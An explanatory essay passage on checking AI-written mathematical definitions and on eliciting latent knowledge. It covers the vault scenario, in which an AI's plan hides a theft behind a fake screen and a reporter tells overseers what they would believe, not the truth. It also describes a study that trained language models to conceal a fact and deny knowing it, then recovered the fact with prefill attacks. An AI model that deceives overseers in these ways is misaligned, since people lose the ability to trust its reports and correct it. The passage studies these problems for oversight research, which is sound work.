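Min and colleagues argue that AI systems should formalise whole theories, including axioms, definitions, notation and lemmas, instead of translating one theorem at a time. They call this theory-level autoformalisation. One reason they give is that nobody can state a theorem formally until someone has defined its terms. Another is that major discoveries usually need new abstractions. Galois needed groups to explain why no general formula solves equations of degree five. Alexander Grothendieck's étale cohomology, a new way to assign algebraic structures to systems of equations, eventually allowed Pierre Deligne to prove the Weil conjectures. Min and colleagues hope that, once machines have formalised much of mathematics and science, they can search the resulting library for common patterns, turn these into new concepts and use them to prove new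 results.

Each new concept adds definitions that a person has to read, and reading them has not sped up as much as formalisation has. Claude took eleven days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, whereas people took eleven years to formalise the Kepler conjecture, which is about how densely spheres can be packed. The quality of AI-written definitions is also a concern. Jana and colleagues cite an expert review of the Fermat project, which found that Claude was good at repairing individual proofs but wrote poor definitions.

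Tanswell and Berg add that people are badly suited to this work. They borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for an arrangement in which a machine does the creative work and a person watches for errors. As the machine improves, its errors become rarer and staying alert for them gets harder. They don't think autoformalisation solves the problem, because someone still has to check the formal text an AI model produces against the original.

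Checking a new definition matters most when the concept it defines appears in the theorem itself. Deligne used étale cohomology to prove a bound in the Weil conjectures, which concern the number of solutions of polynomial equations in finite number systems. For a large family of equations, the bound can be stated without mentioning étale cohomology, so readers can understand the result without learning the concept. If a machine invented a concept like this and used it only inside a proof, conservativity would guarantee that the result could also be proved without it. Galois's criterion for solving polynomial equations by radicals, however, includes the concept of a solvable group in its statement, so readers need to understand that definition to know what the criterion says.

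Tanswell and Berg also have in mind someone who checks entire proofs, whereas a reader of a Lean theorem has to examine only the definitions behind its statement. Once people have tested a definition of the real numbers, they don't have to repeat the tests for each theorem that uses it. A good abstraction can also reduce the reading, since one definition of "group" replaces separate theories of permutations, matrices and symmetries.

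Overseers could measure how well people do this smaller task. Airport security services project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to keep staff alert and to record how many they notice. An overseer could similarly plant faulty definitions, such as the one that makes 341 prime, among those that reviewers receive. The proportion reviewers caught would give a rough estimate of how many real errors they were missing.

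## What if the AI's concept has no human counterpart?

Reviewers can find a fault in a definition of "prime" because someone has written the definition down. A neural network learns distinctions too, but it stores them as millions or billions of numbers that its developers did not choose and cannot easily read. Some of these distinctions may match human concepts, and others may match nothing people have a word for. An overseer who wants to know what the network has worked out has to ask in human words and then decide whether to believe the answer.

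Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this difficulty in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation. They ask how to train an AI system to report facts that its predictions depend on but that people cannot see for themselves.

### The vault and the diamond

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, receives the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system considers many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video people would rate highly. Most sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge only the video.

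Suppose one sequence lets a thief put a screen in front of the camera, showing a picture of the diamond, and then take the diamond. The predicted video shows the diamond still in place. To predict this correctly, the predictor has to take the screen into account, because without it the camera would show an empty pedestal. The predictor therefore has information about the tampering that doesn't appear in the reassuring video it outputs.

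More cameras would help, but a clever enough plan could fool them all. Christiano and colleagues also dislike needing ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. They would rather train another component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

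### Two reporters with the same training record

To train the reporter, developers need questions with known answers. They can get these from simple situations in which people can tell what happened. They then hope that a reporter trained on easy questions will also answer hard ones honestly.

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people who label the examples each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of quantities joined by arrows, with probabilities for how each quantity depends on those that point to it. The two diagrams differ. A person's might contain the quantity "where the diamond is", with values such as "in the vault", "in a thief's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor's might contain a separate quantity for each point in space, recording what is there.

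To answer "Is the diamond in the room?", a direct translator finds the points where the predictor's diagram places the diamond, then picks the human description that fits those points. A human simulator uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What a person would conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
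|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief covers the theft with a crooked photograph | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief covers the theft with a perfect screen | It is there | No | Yes |

People can correctly label every situation in the table except the perfect screen, and the two reporters agree on all the others. Both reporters therefore get the same training score, so developers can't use it to tell which one they have. If the labelers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them.

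### From better data to ontology identification

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a case where it would fail. One such case rules the method out. They set this high standard because they fear methods that work on human-level systems could fail soon after systems pass that level, leaving little time to find new ones.

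The builder might have a human operator run the vault and label the outcome. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that people could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only for flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that all is well. The operator's label is correct, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks for all hundred flaws, gets it right. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.

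People could learn the physics with the help of AI assistants. The breaker replies that acquiring knowledge by training a network may take far fewer resources than acquiring it by doing science. For example, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might take far more compute to train. Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds little to the compute needed to train the original system.

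If people instead skipped the science and adopted whatever model of the world predicts best, that model might contain nothing labelled "diamond" or "thief". They could predict the video without being able to say whether the diamond was in the room, so they could not label the training examples. They would first have to find what in the unfamiliar model corresponds to their own concept, which is the problem of ontology identification.

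In a tidy mismatch, people might think about solid objects while the AI represents atoms, or the AI might forecast social change from broad patterns without representing individuals. Christiano and colleagues worry more about untidy mismatches, in which people would struggle to recognise the network's workings as concepts at all.

They do not regard the task as hopeless. If aliens handed us the program that simulates our universe, we might soon see how its parts correspond to everyday things, even if discovering its rules ourselves would have taken thousands of years. But they could not yet describe how people would recognise the right correspondence in every case. In 2021 they were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50 or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty.

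Developers could also try to make training more likely to produce the translator by penalising features of the simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, so a penalty on complexity might exclude it. But the translator also becomes complex when the predictor is very large and its concepts are very different from ours. A penalty on computing time is open to a similar objection, though Christiano and colleagues find it more promising because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

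Another penalty would target reporters that wait for the predicted video before they answer. The translator can answer earlier, as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond. But the penalty can fail if the thief first makes the tampering undetectable and only then decides whether to steal. Once the camera shows a false picture, the predictor can predict that people will believe the diamond is there, but not yet whether it will be. A bad reporter that says yes as soon as it can predict either the diamond's presence or people's belief in it would answer before the translator.

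### How far the comparison with conservative extensions goes

The two reporters resemble the strict and loose definitions of "safe" for the ten-state machine. The resemblance is an analogy, and it runs as follows:

1. The questions that people can check correspond to the base language.
2. Attaching a reporter to the predictor corresponds to adding a new term.
3. The translator and the simulator agree on the questions that people can check. Similarly, both definitions of "safe" leave us with the same theorems about which states the machine visits.
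4. The two reporters disagree about hidden tampering. Similarly, the two definitions disagree about whether every reachable state is safe.

In both cases, agreement on the old questions does not tell us which of the two we have.

The blog post *Extension & Universality* applies a related idea to learning. It proposes that a learner's old knowledge and choices should survive when it adds a concept, just as classical mechanics still works at moderate scales after we discover different physics at very small ones. If the learner values situations by a function $f(a, b, c)$ and then adds a quantity $d$, its new function should agree with $f$ on the old situations. Many functions meet this condition. Suppose $f = a + b + c$ and the old situations are those with $d = 0$. Then $a + b + c + d$ and $a + b + c - d$ both agree with $f$ there, but the first treats a large $d$ as good and the second as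 bad.

The analogy with conservative extensions has limits. An overseer can unfold "safe" and read $s < 10$, because the author wrote the definition in a language the overseer knows. Developers can also read every parameter of a trained reporter, but "unfolding" it gives them a vast amount of arithmetic that contains no term for diamonds.

Conservativity also applies to every sentence in the base language, whereas training covers only a finite sample, so a reporter that has answered ten thousand checkable questions correctly may still get the next one wrong.

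In another respect, training is stricter than conservativity. The easy questions already contain "in the room", the phrase whose meaning is at issue, whereas conservativity alone places almost no constraint on sentences that contain "safe". Labelled examples are therefore more like test lemmas, and the human simulator is like the definition of "prime" that gives the right answer for every number up to 340.

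The two cases also differ in whose concept is involved. Christiano and colleagues deliberately restrict themselves to clear questions, such as whether a diamond is in the room. People know what that means, so the danger is that the reporter's answer is false. When a verified theorem is about an AI's own concept, the danger is that readers take a true statement to be about something else.

Despite these differences, correct answers where we can check still do not determine what the answers mean where we can't. An overseer can sometimes settle what a formal definition means by proving a characterisation of it. Christiano and colleagues have no comparable proof for a trained reporter, and the examples that would distinguish the translator from the simulator are the ones people cannot label.

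### Would an automatic method know too much?

Suppose someone invented a method that performed ontology identification automatically. Given a set of cases that people had labelled correctly, it would return a reporter with two guarantees:

- The reporter is cautious. It never answers yes when the truth is no, although it may answer no when the truth is yes.
- The reporter is useful. It answers yes in at least one case outside the labelled set.

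These guarantees sound modest, but there is an argument that they lead to something implausible:

1. Start with a set $E_0$ of cases that people can label.
2. The method returns a reporter that answers yes in some case outside $E_0$. The reporter is cautious, so the answer is correct.
3. Add that case and its label to the set, which gives a larger set $E_1$.
4. Run the method on $E_1$, with a new predictor if necessary, and keep going.

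If the method never gets stuck, the process can end only when the set contains every case whose true answer is yes. Together, the reporters would then form an oracle that answered the question correctly in every case, starting from a few easy examples.

How we extend a concept to strange cases depends on what we want it for. Suppose surgery turned a dog into its exact mirror image. All its organs would work, but it would starve, because the molecules in ordinary food have the wrong handedness for its body. Its owner would not want an AI to call the dog healthy. A mirror-image diamond, however, is as good as the original. To get both cases right, an AI would have to know a good deal about what people value, and examples of ordinary dogs and diamonds do not seem to contain that information.

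Critics have replied that the process could continue forever and still leave most cases out. For example, a program might decide whether an essay is about astrology, but work only on short, simple essays. We can improve it by deleting a space from the end of an essay before judging it. Each round extends the program to essays with one more trailing space, but even infinitely many rounds would only make it ignore trailing spaces.

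Rare errors would also accumulate. If each round independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding a wrong label, the chance of no wrong labels is about 37 per cent after 1,000 rounds and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000.

A more basic objection is that repetition cannot create information. If the original examples don't settle whether a mirrored dog is healthy, no reporter can be certain about it, so the method must eventually stop finding new cases. Defenders of the argument answer that the rounds might be steps in one long calculation that works out what the examples already implied.

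We can show that the examples imply too little by describing two possible worlds in which every labelled case has the same answer but some further case has different answers. This is Padoa's method of two models, applied to a reporter. If the reporter can't distinguish the two worlds, it must answer no in the further case to guarantee that it never gives a wrong yes. Programs can learn to tell cats from dogs, and defenders object that the same reasoning would rule this out. But these programs have no guarantee against error, so their success doesn't help someone who needs one.

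The most effective reply to the argument is to leave out the unclear cases. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" about the mirrored dog, and a planner could stick to plans for which the answer is a clear yes. The theft behind a perfect screen is a clear case, because the diamond is gone even though people can't see that. A method that handled many cases like this would be valuable even if it never became an oracle. Defenders of the argument say a system would need to understand human values even to know where to stop, because geometry alone doesn't show that mirroring is more dangerous than rotation. They admit they have no formal proof of impossibility. Even if their argument is right, people could still study a network piece by piece and find their own concepts in it without an automatic method.

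### Translating without a neutral language

Someone who studies a network in this way needs to know what would make a translation correct. *ELK Thought Dump* (Demski, 2022) begins with the familiar idea that a belief is true if it corresponds to reality, as a map corresponds to the land. To check this correspondence directly, we would have to describe reality in some language, and our theory of meaning would then depend on assumptions about what reality is made of. Demski therefore imagines one limited thinker, Alice, who judges the beliefs of another, Bob, and can compare them only with her own.

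If Alice and Bob have each learned only to predict their own sensory input, it is unclear what a translation between them should preserve, because what is on Alice's left may be on Bob's right. People solve this in practice with descriptions that do not depend on the speaker. For example, someone facing north can say "west" instead of "left". The predictor in the vault has learned only to predict what its camera will record, so it may have no such shared description.

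We might find the predictor's concepts by looking for calculations with the same pattern of cause and effect as the things they represent. In a computer model of a hurricane, for example, a change in air pressure at one place has effects that match those in a real storm. Demski points out that this method fails when a system reasons about the past. If a system infers from wet ground that it has rained, the calculation goes from the ground to the rain, but the rain caused the ground to be wet.

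He then turns to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that to know something, we must believe it in such a way that we would not believe it if it were false. Demski reads this as a demand for correlation. Let $z$ be the full record of the predictor's calculation and $X$ a statement in human language. The translation of $z$ consists of the probabilities

$$P(X \mid z)$$

for every $X$ that interests us, where $P$ covers both the outside world and the predictor's workings. For example, suppose that thefts occur in 1 per cent of cases, and that some internal signal is active in 95 per cent of thefts and 0.1 per cent of other cases. When the signal is active, the probability of a theft is

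$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.91.$$

The numbers are hard to find, because to know that the signal is active in 95 per cent of thefts, we would have to count the thefts that nobody can detect. Demski describes the general problem. If we want to use $P$ to interpret a predictor that uses unfamiliar physics, $P$ must already assign probabilities to human statements in worlds governed by that physics, so whoever supplies $P$ has already solved a translation problem.

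He also considers letting $P$ be the judgement people would reach if they could study the predictor for as long as they liked. He concedes that this sounds absurd, because it amounts to asking people to work out the answer. But he argues that if unlimited thought would lead people to reject a reporter, they could never have good reason to trust it. Other methods can be judged by this standard, though nobody could apply it in full.

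### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Researchers can use chess to test whether people can learn a concept from a machine, because the rules determine who wins and tournaments identify the best human players. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without using human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can nevertheless be recovered from its network.

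The overlap may be smaller in the parts of a network that matter most for strong play. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network, which has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level. They could identify concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which drive the network's performance. The deeper layers might still contain these concepts in a form the test did not detect.

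Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that the program has and people lack. They did not need to know in advance what these were. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. Let $z_t$ describe the network's internal state $t$ moves along the line it chose, and $z'_t$ its state along a line it rejected. The researchers searched for a list of numbers $v$, most of them zero, such that

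$$v \cdot z_t \;\geq\; v \cdot z'_t$$

at each step and for each rejected line. Such a $v$ stands for something that is more strongly present in the lines AlphaZero prefers.

Been Kim, one of the researchers, explained in her talk *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023) how they filtered the candidate concepts. They taught each one to a second program through examples and kept the concept only if that program then chose moves more like AlphaZero's in new positions. This test removed 96 per cent of the candidates. They also required each concept to be easier to reconstruct from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games.

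Four grandmasters then chose moves in a set of positions, saw what AlphaZero would have played, and chose moves in a new set. They received no other explanation. According to Kim, all four did better in the new set, some of them significantly, but there were concepts that none of them learned. In one opening position, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a sound developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 and went on to give up its queen for pieces that players normally value at only two-thirds as much. The exchange brought no immediate gain, such as checkmate, but it gave AlphaZero a lasting advantage in position. The grandmaster could follow the idea in hindsight and called it clever.

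This is good evidence that people can learn something useful from a network before anyone has put it into words. But four players are a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers also chose concepts because they were teachable, so we can't infer from the result how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

The study also measured moves, so a grandmaster who starts to choose AlphaZero's moves may have acquired its concept or a different one that leads to the same moves in the test positions. This matters little in chess, where a winning move is good whatever idea led to it. But in the vault, a person who learned a concept that matched the predictor's only in the test cases could approve a theft.

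### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim later argued, in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), that people should coin words for machine concepts like these that they need to learn, and for human concepts they want to teach machines. They think a familiar word encourages researchers to see what they expect. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and researchers came to call it the "sentiment neuron". They would write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one. Renaming a predicate "x17" before back-translation guards against the same mistake.

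They also describe a way to add a word to a language model. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Researchers create an embedding for a new word $w$, put $w$ into prompts, and supply pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Training changes only the new embedding, until the model favours the preferred answers. Everything else in the model stays fixed, so for any prompt $x$ that does not contain $w$,

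$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x),$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the answer $y$. This resembles conservativity, because adding the word does not change how the model responds to the old vocabulary. The guarantee also has a similar limit, since it does not establish what $w$ means.

Hewitt and colleagues tried the method on Gemma, a language model from Google. They trained one word to carry the human idea of variety, then asked the model to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, and its chance of finding the right number within 100 guesses was only about 20 per cent. Random guessing would reach 69 per cent after 10 guesses. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses varied much more. A similar word for length led Gemma to write many more answers of the requested 400 to 1,000 words. It had written none of that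 length in their test without the word.

A third word was meant to convey one of Gemma's concepts to humans. Gemma wrote several answers to each request and scored them, and the researchers trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" the new word, Gemma wrote an effusive recipe. When they asked for one that was "extremely not" the new word, it refused, and refusals were often the answers it scored lowest. Across 50 samples of each kind, Gemma's average score was 3.8 out of 5 for the "extremely" answers and 3.2 for the "extremely not" answers. The word therefore captured some of what Gemma scores highly, but the difference is small. The researchers also had to infer the word's meaning from sample answers, so they could have misunderstood it, as a reader can when inferring a definition from a few examples.

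Some people object that existing language is enough, because we can always describe a new concept with a longer phrase. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but say that without a short word such as "house" we could not easily build on the concept with words like "houseboat". They may concede too much, because Beth's theorem does not guarantee an explicit definition for a word that a model learned from examples instead of axioms.

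In a later experiment, reported in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers asked models to describe new words themselves. They trained one word to make a model give incorrect answers. The word's embedding started as a copy of the embedding for "single", which gave no hint of the new meaning. They then asked the model a series of questions about the word, sometimes writing the start of its reply. Another model, Gemini, summarised the replies and correctly stated that the word referred to incorrect answers. The researchers assessed the replies as a whole because not every question produced a useful description for every word.

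In this case the researchers knew the right description because they had chosen the concept. For a concept that no person has, they could not check whether the model's description was right. The model might also describe the word in terms that people find plausible, as the human simulator would.

### Getting a model to reveal what it denies

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of language models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One family wrote replies that fitted a female user, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. A separate language model, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess the secret, using some techniques that relied only on the trained model's text and others that examined its internal calculations.

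Prefill attacks were the most effective techniques in all three settings. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply and the model continues it. If the auditor begins with "The user's gender is", for example, the model tends to complete the sentence instead of denying that it knows.

This is more encouraging than the vault story, because the auditor could recover the secret without understanding how the network represented it. But the developers had trained the model to hide a fact that it could already express in English. A prefill attack cannot make the predictor in the vault translate a concept it has no words for. If a human simulator answered the questions, prefilling its reply could still elicit only what a person would believe.

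Cywiński and colleagues could also score each guess, because they had planted the secret themselves. An auditor who found an unexpected answer in a real system would need some other evidence that it was true. The auditor could check "The user is female" by asking the user, for example, but might not know how to check a description of a concept that nobody shares.
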